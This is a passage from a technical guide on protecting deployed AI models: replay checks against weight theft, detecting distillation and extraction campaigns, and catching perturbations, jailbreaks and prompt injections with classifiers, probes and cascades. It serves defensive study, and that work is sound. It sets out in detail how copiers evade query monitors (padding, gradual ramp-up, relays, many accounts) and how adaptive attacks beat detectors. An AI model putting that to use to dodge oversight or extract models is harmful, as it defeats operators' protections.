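The verifier also has to copy the server's sampling method exactly. Some servers skip the random draw when only one candidate token is left. If the verifier doesn't skip it too, its later draws won't match the server's, and correctly sampled tokens will start to look suspicious. Some versions of speculative decoding accept any draft token that is likely enough. This gives the thief more acceptable tokens to choose from, unless the verifier replays the draft model as well.

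Replay doesn't detect someone who trains a copy on the model's ordinary answers, because those answers are genuine.

### Finding bugs with the same system

Anything that makes the server's choices differ from the trusted copy's, including an ordinary mistake, raises the number of flags. For example, replaying a small sample of answers would have exposed the sampling bug that put Thai and Chinese characters into Claude's replies. Karvonen and colleagues also mention an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool calls were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to those of a reference version.

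This gives an operator a reason to build the system even if theft seems unlikely, and regular use shows whether the logs and seeds are good enough for a replay. It also means most alarms will probably come from bugs or software updates. A thief could therefore start stealing weights on the day of an update, when engineers expect more flags. The operator should update the verification server first and set a new baseline on trusted machines before the new version goes live, so that engineers still have to explain any rise in flags.

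## Detecting attempts to copy a model through its answers

Replay can't detect a customer who trains a copy on genuine answers, so the operator has to monitor the questions and the accounts that send them. The signs to look for depend on whether the copier wants the model's weights or only its behaviour.

### Recovering exact weights

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of two commercial models through ordinary API access. A language model's last step is a multiplication. The model has condensed the prompt into a list *h* of *d* numbers, and it multiplies that list by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

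*ℓ* = *W* × *h*

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and *d* is 1,024. Each list of scores then has 50,000 entries, all computed from 1,024 numbers. Once an attacker has collected 1,024 sufficiently different lists, every further list is a weighted sum of those, so the attacker learns *d*. The attacker can also use these lists to recover *W*, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

Services returned scores for only the few most likely tokens, but some let customers raise the score of any token through a setting called logit bias. An attacker could raise an unlikely token's score enough for the service to return it, subtract the added amount, and repeat this for the rest of the vocabulary. Researchers used this method to recover the whole last layer of OpenAI's small models ada and babbage for under $20, and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost less than $2,000.

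OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The researchers proposed refusing requests that combine logit bias with returned scores as one defence. Operators can block the cheapest method by returning only text, but some customers use the scores to judge how confident the model is. The attack did not recover the earlier layers, which hold most of a model's weights.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

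Most copiers train their own model on the original model's answers, which is called distillation and doesn't require the original's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a model without its owner's permission is a form of extraction.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. A single prompt could look harmless, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain every step, but variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts revealed the copying. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

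In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. These included the relays in which customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek unknowingly received Claude's answers. The number of requests per account varied greatly.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Days | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | 1 | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
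| Zhipu, one pipeline | 770,609 | 10 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 10 | 5,380 | Under 6 |

These averages assume that every account was active throughout. The Zhipu row also assumes that the 273 accounts carried all of that pipeline's traffic.

An account that sends 860 requests a day averages one every 100 seconds. That would be strange for a person but not for a company's automated coding tool. An account that sends five or six a day looks like almost any other account. The relay was also a small part of Moonshot's activity, since Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July.

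Alibaba's total for those three months was over 151 million exchanges. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that in June Anthropic had told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. Even at the peak rate, the other 122 million would have taken about 41 days, so Anthropic probably also found traffic that it had missed. A provider's first estimate of a campaign's size may therefore be far too low.

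Several of the labs also extracted Claude's normally hidden reasoning, which is valuable for training because it shows the student model how to reach an answer.

### The US advisory and the denials

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published advisory AA26-251A, which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of distilling frontier AI models. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

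The agencies add that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated it.

A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In July, China had rejected a separate US accusation against Moonshot and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

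Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, defended distillation as a common way to compress models. He told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that the accusations were meant to hold China back. Anthropic later included SenseTime among the labs it named.

These replies dispute the motive and the label more than the account data. Outsiders can't check that data because Anthropic has published counts and descriptions but not the underlying logs. The advisory supports Anthropic's claims and extends them to other companies' models, but it isn't entirely independent evidence because it repeats some of Anthropic's details, such as MiniMax's switch within 24 hours.

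### Watching one account at a time

Early detectors looked for odd patterns within a single account, mostly to protect image classifiers. PRADA (2019) measured how far each new query lay from the account's earlier ones. For ordinary users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Many early attacks made new queries by slightly changing old ones, which distorted the curve. SEAT (2021) trained a small network to recognise altered versions of the same query and flagged accounts that sent too many of them.

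A copier can respond by opening more accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports that SEAT forced attackers who adapted to it to use 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. That is little protection against the proxy services of 2026, which resell access to models that buyers can't get directly. Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests.

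Signals from individual accounts are still easy to collect. SecureWorld reports that the US agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately and for subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price. The agencies also describe frequent switching between models and thousands to millions of queries on one topic. Providers could use these signals to find accounts as busy as Alibaba's, but not ones that send a few ordinary-looking requests a day. When Khilar spread campaigns over 50 accounts of typical volume, detectors that examined accounts separately caught at most 1 per cent of them.

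### Comparing a batch of traffic with past traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test traffic in bulk, whichever accounts it comes from. Their detector takes a batch of 1,500 queries and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then compares the batch with past harmless traffic using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If *k* is a similarity score that is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones,

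MMD² = average *k*(past, past) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 × average *k*(past, new)

Like the formula for comparing two sets of answers, this one gives a result close to zero when both batches have the same mix of topics. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing harmless batches with each other, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

The table gives average results for 14 combinations of extraction queries and ordinary queries. The SEAT and PRADA rows use versions adapted to batches, so they don't measure how well the original methods perform the task they were designed for.

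| Detector | Harmless batches flagged | Caught when 5% of queries are the copier's | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

A service with a million requests a day would test about 667 batches and get about two false alarms. However, much of the harmless text in these tests came from fixed collections such as film reviews and reading-comprehension questions, while the topics in real traffic change from week to week.

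Khilar tested the same method on real chat logs with a target of 1 per cent false alarms, but it flagged 11.6 per cent of harmless samples. It caught 60 per cent of campaigns that used a dataset of maths questions. An operator should therefore test this detector on several months of its own traffic before relying on the 0.3 per cent figure. Even a correct alarm covers a whole batch and doesn't identify the accounts responsible.

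### Looking for accounts that move together

Khilar's own monitor is designed for cases where payment and network data have failed to connect the accounts, so the provider has only their queries to go on. Each week, it works as follows:

1. It turns every query *x* into an embedding *φ*(*x*).
2. It summarises each account by passing its embeddings through a few hundred random waves and adding up the results. For a wave *ω*, the sum is *ρ*(*ω*) = Σ e^(−i*ω*·*φ*(*x*)). Queries on the same topic reinforce each other in this sum, while scattered ones largely cancel out.
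3. It subtracts what the previous four weeks of traffic would predict and rescales the result. This leaves each account's deviation from normal.
4. It compares every pair of accounts and picks out the group whose deviations are most closely aligned. Technically, it takes the main eigenvector of the table of similarities and keeps the fewest accounts that carry half of its weight.
5. It scores the group. The score is high if the group's queries concentrate on one broad topic without being near-copies of each other.
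6. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than about 99 per cent of those from past weeks.

Step 4 determines how well the monitor handles padding, in which the copier mixes ordinary questions into every account. Suppose that without padding, each of the copier's accounts deviates from normal by 10 units towards school maths, while one student's account deviates by 12 units towards chemistry. If half of the copier's questions are padding, its accounts deviate by only about 5 units, so a method that gives more weight to large deviations will focus on the student's account.

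But the padded accounts still deviate in the same direction. Khilar's best version, which Khilar calls hollowed selection, therefore scales all deviations to the same length and ignores each account's similarity to itself.

In step 6, the past scores have to come from whole, real weeks, because ordinary users' activity is also correlated. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. If the provider calibrated the monitor on shuffled data, the baseline would not include these harmless groups, so they would set off false alarms.

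A copying campaign is detectable only if it stands out more than that week's most distinctive harmless group of accounts. In the weeks Khilar used for development, accounts moved together 1.14 times as strongly as in shuffled data, compared with 2.22 times in a later period of the same service. Operators therefore need to measure this regularly on their own traffic.

### A test on 17 untouched weeks

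The data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million English messages from April 2023 to April 2024, treating each hashed IP address as one account. Design choices made after seeing results on this data could make the monitor look better than it was, so Khilar froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. Khilar used the 31 weeks before them only for calibration.

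In each test, 50 of the copier's accounts replaced ordinary ones and together sent about 1,640 queries a week. That is fewer than five a day per account, similar to the rate in Moonshot's relay. The table compares three ways of choosing the suspicious group.

| Traffic | Selection by size of deviation | Hollowed selection | Best of up to 20 hollowed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
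| Questions from a maths dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Same dataset, half padding | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' questions, with extra maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless benchmark run from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless benchmark run from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

All three versions caught undisguised campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks. Only hollowed selection still worked against padding, with a detection rate of 50 to 96 per cent depending on the campaign, the embedding model and whether the test covered all of the week's active accounts. The false-alarm rate was about twice the intended 1 per cent, but this is a rough estimate from only 17 weeks of data.

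In the development weeks, almost every account that the size-based version flagged belonged to the copier, but it flagged only 12 to 31 per cent of the copier's accounts. That is enough to start an investigation, but banning only the flagged accounts would leave most of the campaign running.

### Benchmarking, slow starts and large populations

The last two rows of the table show the monitor's most awkward false alarms. The benchmark was GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems. If the insurer checks a new model version by sending it thousands of similar test claims from ten service accounts, the monitor may well flag those accounts, because it detects groups that turn to an unusual topic, whatever the reason. The provider therefore needs a person to review each alarm, and could let customers register large evaluations in advance.

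A copier can also make the monitor treat the campaign as normal by increasing it gradually. When Khilar did this over eight weeks, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98 to 32 per cent. The rate for the version that considers up to 20 groups fell from 89 per cent to zero. The threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so the copier's own traffic sets it once that traffic makes up more than 1 per cent of the calibration data.

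Keeping an old, frozen baseline alongside the current one helps somewhat. In the development weeks, it raised the size-based version's detection rate against attackers who start slowly from 12 to 44 per cent, but false alarms rose to 5.2 per cent.

Scale is a bigger obstacle for a large provider. In the main tests, the copier controlled 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts in each sample. At shares of 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near the target. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would exceed that share only on a service with fewer than about 215,000 active accounts. In these larger populations, the copier's accounts still scored above the threshold when Khilar pointed the monitor at them, but the monitor's own search selected other groups first.

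The data differ from a commercial API's traffic in several ways:

- WildChat contains consumer chat, while much API traffic comes from scripts and agents. Harmless accounts on an API probably resemble each other more, which would make a campaign harder to see.
- An internet address is a poor substitute for an account. Several people may share one, and one person may use several.
- The main tests left out accounts with fewer than ten queries a week, where a patient copier could hide.

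### How much a careful copier can take

To avoid standing out, a copier could send the same mix of questions as everyone else, with slightly more of the useful kind. If a share *p* of ordinary questions is useful to the copier, then *n* such questions contain *pn* useful ones anyway. Khilar derives a limit on how many more the copier can add before a monitor with false-alarm rate *α* would be expected to notice:

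extra ≈ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) × *n* × ln(1/*α*))

In WildChat, 1.48 per cent of questions were about the kind of maths the copier wanted. Over twelve weeks at 1,640 queries a week, *n* is 19,680, and about 291 of those questions would be useful anyway. With *α* at 1 per cent,

extra ≈ √(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605) ≈ 51

The copier therefore gets about 342 useful answers from nearly 20,000 queries. Khilar calls this a square-root law, because sending four times as many queries only doubles the number of extra useful answers.

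The law limits only the extra questions, so a copier with enough money can get around it by sending more traffic. By the same formula, 3,000 useful answers would take about 192,000 queries, or 64 for each useful one. A campaign as large as Alibaba's would contain about 2.2 million useful questions even if it were made up entirely of ordinary ones.

The law is also weaker for common skills. If 30 per cent of a service's traffic were coding, a copier interested in coding would get about 5,900 useful answers from the same 19,680 queries and could add about 195 more. Anthropic's reports list coding among the main targets.

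The formula assumes that the provider knows which accounts to watch and exactly what normal traffic looks like, and both assumptions favour the provider. It also assumes that queries are independent and that only their topics can reveal the copier, so a monitor that used timing or writing style might do better.

Khilar also measured what copiers gained by training a small model, SmolLM2-360M, on the answers. Before this training, the model solved 3.5 per cent of GSM8K problems.

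| 3,000 queries taken from | Gain in percentage points | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| The maths dataset | 10.4 | Almost every week |
| The dataset, half padding | 7.6 | Often, by hollowed selection |
| Rewritten problems, chosen to resemble real users' questions | 4.4 | Not detected |
| Real users' questions, with extra maths | 2.2 | Hardly ever |

In this experiment, the copier lost at least 58 per cent of the gain by avoiding detection. But this result comes from one small model on one benchmark, and the smaller gains amount to fewer than 20 of the 400 test problems. A different model, which already had most of the skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 queries, and padding did not reduce that gain. Better-trained students may therefore need so little data that a provider has almost no time to notice the copying.

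### Relays of real users' requests

The stealthy attackers in these tests ran short of useful questions that looked natural. A company that forwards its own customers' requests doesn't have this problem, because its customers keep sending new ones. If its accounts send the same mix of questions as harmless accounts, no analysis of the questions can tell the two groups apart.

Khilar proves a simple version of this. Suppose a harmless group with exactly the same behaviour as the relay appears in 20 per cent of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks. Any detector will flag the relay and the harmless group at the same rate, so to stay within the false-alarm limit it can catch the relay at most 5 per cent of the time.

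Real relays may not match ordinary accounts so closely. An account that carries many people's requests might switch between languages and subjects within minutes, and DeepSeek relayed requests only from users of certain coding tools. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, so it isn't clear how much these differences would help detect one.

### Linking accounts by payment, network and device

Anthropic found the relays, and account data are an important part of its defences. In the February campaigns, it found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across DeepSeek's accounts. It also matched internet addresses and compared findings with other companies. Using request metadata, Anthropic traced requests to specific DeepSeek researchers and found matches with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

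A provider can look for clusters of connected accounts by linking any two that share a payment card, an address or a device. Rare details should count for more than common ones. Two accounts that use the same card are probably connected, while a thousand that share a university's internet address probably aren't. Unusual software settings, such as a rare combination of program versions, can also link accounts that use different cards and networks.

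Copiers try to remove these traces. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers, whose payment records are genuine. The US agencies describe systems that automatically strip identifying details from requests.

A cluster may also identify only the reseller. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second, and some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To attribute a campaign to a company, an investigator needs further evidence from the requests, such as the fixed prompt that Alibaba's pipeline added to each one.

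Account data and query monitoring work better together. In Khilar's tests, an investigator who knew 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts could find 96 to 100 per cent of them by adding the accounts with the most similar deviations. This worked in populations of 2,500 to 10,000, where the monitor alone was unreliable. The tests assumed that the investigator knew the campaign's size and had an ideal threshold, so real results would probably be worse.

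Another clue is where traffic moves after a ban. Khilar proposes slowing a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether other accounts become busier at those times. In simulations, the twelve-week test caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the slowed group. But it also flagged a harmless team with backup accounts 82 to 98 per cent of the time.

### Making the answers less useful to a copier

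Because detection is unreliable, providers also limit what a copier can get from each answer. Anthropic has made several changes:

- Claude summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, which makes saved transcripts less useful for training.
- Since Claude Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't edit the instructions, tools or messages that come before a piece of hidden reasoning. Attackers had often made such edits to get Claude to reveal it.
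- Classifiers look for attempts at extraction, and Anthropic blocks the requests and bans the accounts when it is confident of the cause.
- Accounts that show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country may have to verify their identity.

Anthropic doesn't report how much each change reduced copying. The US agencies also suggest covertly giving suspected copiers worse answers, which would harm any customer the provider wrongly suspected.

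These measures don't cover transcripts that someone else collects. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, while MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. People who use such services ask questions for their own purposes, and the copying begins only after the provider has sent the answers. The provider can look for the reseller's accounts, but it can't tell from the questions what the reseller does with the answers.

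## Detecting adversarial inputs as they arrive

Someone copying a model needs thousands of answers, which gives the provider time to notice a pattern. An adversarial input can do its damage in one request, so the operator may have to detect it in the time it takes to generate a reply. The signs the operator can look for depend on the attacker's goal.

### Three kinds of attack and their traces

A perturbation is a small change to an image, sound or text that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. If an insurer uses software to grade car damage from photographs, a claimant could alter the pixels in a photo of a scratched bumper so that the software classifies the car as a wreck, even though a person would still see only the scratch.

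A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its operator forbids, such as working malware.

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. For example, a repair invoice might contain an instruction for the insurer's AI agent to approve the claim, written in white text on a white background.

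| Attack | Trace in the input | Trace elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Unnatural fine detail; an answer that changes when the image is slightly blurred | Many near-identical queries while the attacker looks for a version that works |
| Jailbreak | A forbidden subject, or an odd attempt to disguise one | The model's answer and its internal activations |
| Prompt injection | Text that gives the agent orders, in a document that should only inform it | An action the user never asked for |

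### Inspecting one image at a time

Perturbations work because many tiny changes can add up. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 colour values. Suppose, as a simplification, that a classifier's score is a weighted sum of those values and that each weight has a size of 0.01. Changing every value by 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1), always in the direction that raises the score, adds

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15

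Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04. An adversarial perturbation is therefore faint but highly coordinated, and early detectors tried to detect that coordination. Some used a second classifier trained on known attacks. Others ran the model on both the original image and a copy with fewer colours or a slight blur, and flagged the image if the two answers differed. Still others checked whether the model's activations resembled those for ordinary images.

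These detectors did well against attackers who didn't know about them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner adapted their attacks to each of ten published detectors and defeated them all. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues did the same to 13 newer defences against perturbations, though the inventors of most of these defences had already tried to test them against adaptive attackers.

Tramèr gave a theoretical reason in 2022. A detector that never fails for changes up to size *ε* could be used to build a classifier that resists changes of size *ε*/2. If someone has altered an image by at most *ε*/2, a search of everything within *ε*/2 of the altered image must find one that the detector accepts, because the unaltered original is in that range. Any image found this way is within *ε* of the original, so the detector's guarantee applies and the existing classifier's label is correct. The search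 would be hopelessly slow. Still, researchers had tried for years to build very robust classifiers, with limited success, and Tramèr found that 11 of 13 detectors, if the claims made for them were true, would imply a classifier far more robust than any known.

*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues) cites this work in warning that the reported accuracy of many attack detectors is disputed. The paper still recommends monitors, but an operator should treat a published detection rate as the rate for attackers who don't know the detector is there.

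### Watching for the search

An attacker who can't see the model's weights usually has to find a perturbation by trial and error. Each attempt is a slightly altered copy of the last, and a search can take thousands of queries. A stateful detector remembers earlier queries and looks for these near-copies. Blacklight, which researchers at the University of Chicago and elsewhere published in 2022, does this in four steps:

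1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It slides a window along the rounded values and hashes each stretch.
3. It keeps a small selection of the hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier queries from every account, and flags the image if too many hashes match.

Comparing hashes is much faster than comparing images. If each fingerprint holds 50 hashes of 32 bytes, the fingerprints of 10 million images take up 16 GB. Because the comparison covers all accounts, opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker. Blacklight caught all eight attacks its developers tested, often after a handful of queries.

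A year later, Feng and colleagues adapted existing attacks to evade stateful detectors, including Blacklight, and raised the attacks' success rate from almost zero to almost 100 per cent on several datasets. Stateful detection also misses an attacker who searches for an adversarial image on a private copy of the model and sends the service only the finished image.

Checking for near-copies is still worthwhile because it makes the simplest attacks harder. The operator should first check how often honest customers send them. A policyholder who photographs the same dent five times in a row could look a lot like an attacker.

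### Classifiers that read prompts and answers

Language models need a different kind of detector, because a jailbreak can be natural text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used two fine-tuned language models as classifiers, one to check the main model's inputs and the other to check its outputs. Their training examples come from a "constitution", a written list of permitted topics, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for each topic, and software then translates, rephrases and disguises them to add variety. To cover a new danger, the operator edits the list and retrains the classifiers.

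The output classifier scores the answer at every token, so it can stop a reply halfway through without holding back the whole text.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and it is easy to mix up their results:

- **The prototype** faced 405 invited participants, who could earn up to $15,000 and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. None got all ten forbidden questions answered in even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, this version also refused far too many harmless requests.
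- **The later version** refused over 95 per cent of a held-out set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real traffic and added 23.7 per cent to the computing cost.

The usable false-refusal rate therefore belongs to a system that the paper tested with automated attacks, not to the one that withstood the participants.

The trial also exposed a programming error outside the classifiers that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found the error. Operators should test the code that stops a flagged answer as carefully as they test the classifier.

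In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found further weaknesses in this design, including that an answer can look harmless when a classifier reads it without the question. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the preceding conversation, and then looked for ways to reduce the compute it needed. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

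| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

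The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. If the older design added about 24 per cent to the compute needed to run the model, as reported in the 2025 paper, the newest adds less than 1 per cent.

The ranking by robustness is less certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for one success in 198,000 attempts includes rates of up to 5.6 successes in that many attempts, which is higher than the oldest system's rate. The bounty terms, the questions and the protected models also changed between tests. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the newest system produced no universal jailbreak, which is more informative than the ranking. The bounty programme also produced no universal jailbreak of the small-then-larger system, but experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

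Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 rate of 0.38 per cent. Their version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement came before the new architecture.

### Probes that read activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it protects. In its simplest form, it multiplies the list of activations *h*ₜ at token *t* by a learned list of weights *w* and adds a constant:

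*s*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*

A high *s*ₜ is a sign of harm. The model already computes *h*ₜ when generating its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

The difficulty is turning thousands of token scores into one decision. Suppose an attacker puts a 50-token harmful request into a 900,000-token prompt that is mostly code. Harmful tokens score 8 and harmless ones score −1.

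- The average over the whole prompt is about −1, so the probe sees nothing.
- The highest single score is 8, so the probe catches the request. But if one harmless token in a million also scores 8 by accident, a harmless prompt of this length has a 59 per cent chance of setting off the alarm.
- The highest average over any ten tokens in a row is also 8 for the harmful request. One stray token among nine ordinary ones averages −0.1, which is easy to ignore.

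In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report running into both problems at Google. Their probes are meant to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged all the scores missed 99 per cent of attacks hidden in long prompts. One that relied on single high scores missed none but flagged 44 per cent of long, ordinary prompts. They chose a probe that uses ten-token windows and gives some tokens more weight than others. They trained it only on short prompts, because training on long ones took 22 times the resources.

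| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Google's chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary short coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short and direct | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Inside a very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Built up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
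| Disguised by another AI model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe detects direct attacks as well as a full language model does and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but it misses twice as many disguised attacks. Google has used the findings to add probes to its live Gemini service.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, built for Reflection AI's Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running summary at every token, so each score also reflects earlier messages. The developers labelled over a million separate passages instead of whole conversations, which trains the probe to flag a harmful request but not the refusal that follows it.

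The probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7 per cent. Both had thresholds meant to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations. In the final test, which used deliberately difficult material, the probe flagged 5.44 per cent of them. It flagged 0.56 per cent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions.

The comparison favours the probe in two ways. The probe had specialised training, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per passage. The researchers also left out passages whose harmfulness their labelling system couldn't settle, so the 93.1 per cent figure applies only to the clearer cases. On single requests outside a long conversation, all three language models they tested did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

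A probe can slow the service even if it needs little computation. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a GPU with Beam, output fell by 4.8 per cent, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, because the server holds each token until its score arrives. Moving the probe to its own GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6 per cent, but the operator must then pay for a fifth GPU in addition to the four that run the model.

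### Why rare attacks need more than one stage

A service might receive 10 million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and screen them with a detector that catches 95 per cent of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. A second detector then checks every request the first one flags. It also catches 95 per cent of attacks, but its false-positive rate is 1 per cent.

| | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
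|---|---|---|---|
| After the first detector | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After both | About 90 | About 100 | 47% |

The second detector misses five of the attacks flagged by the first and removes 99 per cent of the false alarms. It can be slow and expensive to run because it checks only about 10,000 requests. But it can't catch attacks that the first detector missed, so the operator should give the first detector a low threshold for flagging requests.

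This arrangement is called a cascade. If the first check costs *c*₁ per request, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *e* of the traffic, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' small-then-larger system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic, for an average of 0.43 *c*₂ per request. A probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5 per cent, for an average of 0.055 *c*₂, which accounts for the eightfold saving they report. The final decision on the requests the probe passes on combines both scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

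In Google's cascade, the probe clears prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe sent 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either detector alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

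Even a good cascade produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. At the newest Anthropic system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, a service with 10 million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them. If only 100 of the day's requests were malicious, at least 98 per cent of the refusals would be mistakes.

### When two detectors make the same mistake

The figure of 100 false alarms assumes that the two detectors err independently. They often don't, because the same requests are hard for both. In Google's tests, legitimate security questions triggered false alarms from the probe about ten times as often as ordinary prompts did, and from Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly 50 times as often.

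Suppose such questions make up 2 per cent of harmless traffic, and that within each type of request the two detectors do err independently. The probe then flags 0.82 per cent of all harmless requests and Flash 0.58 per cent. Multiplying those overall rates predicts 472 requests in 10 million that both flag. Working through the two types separately gives a different answer:

- ordinary requests: 9.8 million × 0.7% × 0.3% ≈ 206
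- security questions: 200,000 × 6.71% × 14.09% ≈ 1,891

The total is about 2,100, more than four times the prediction, and nine-tenths of it falls on people with a legitimate interest in security. Missed attacks can cluster in the same way, because a disguise that fools one text classifier may well fool another trained on similar data.

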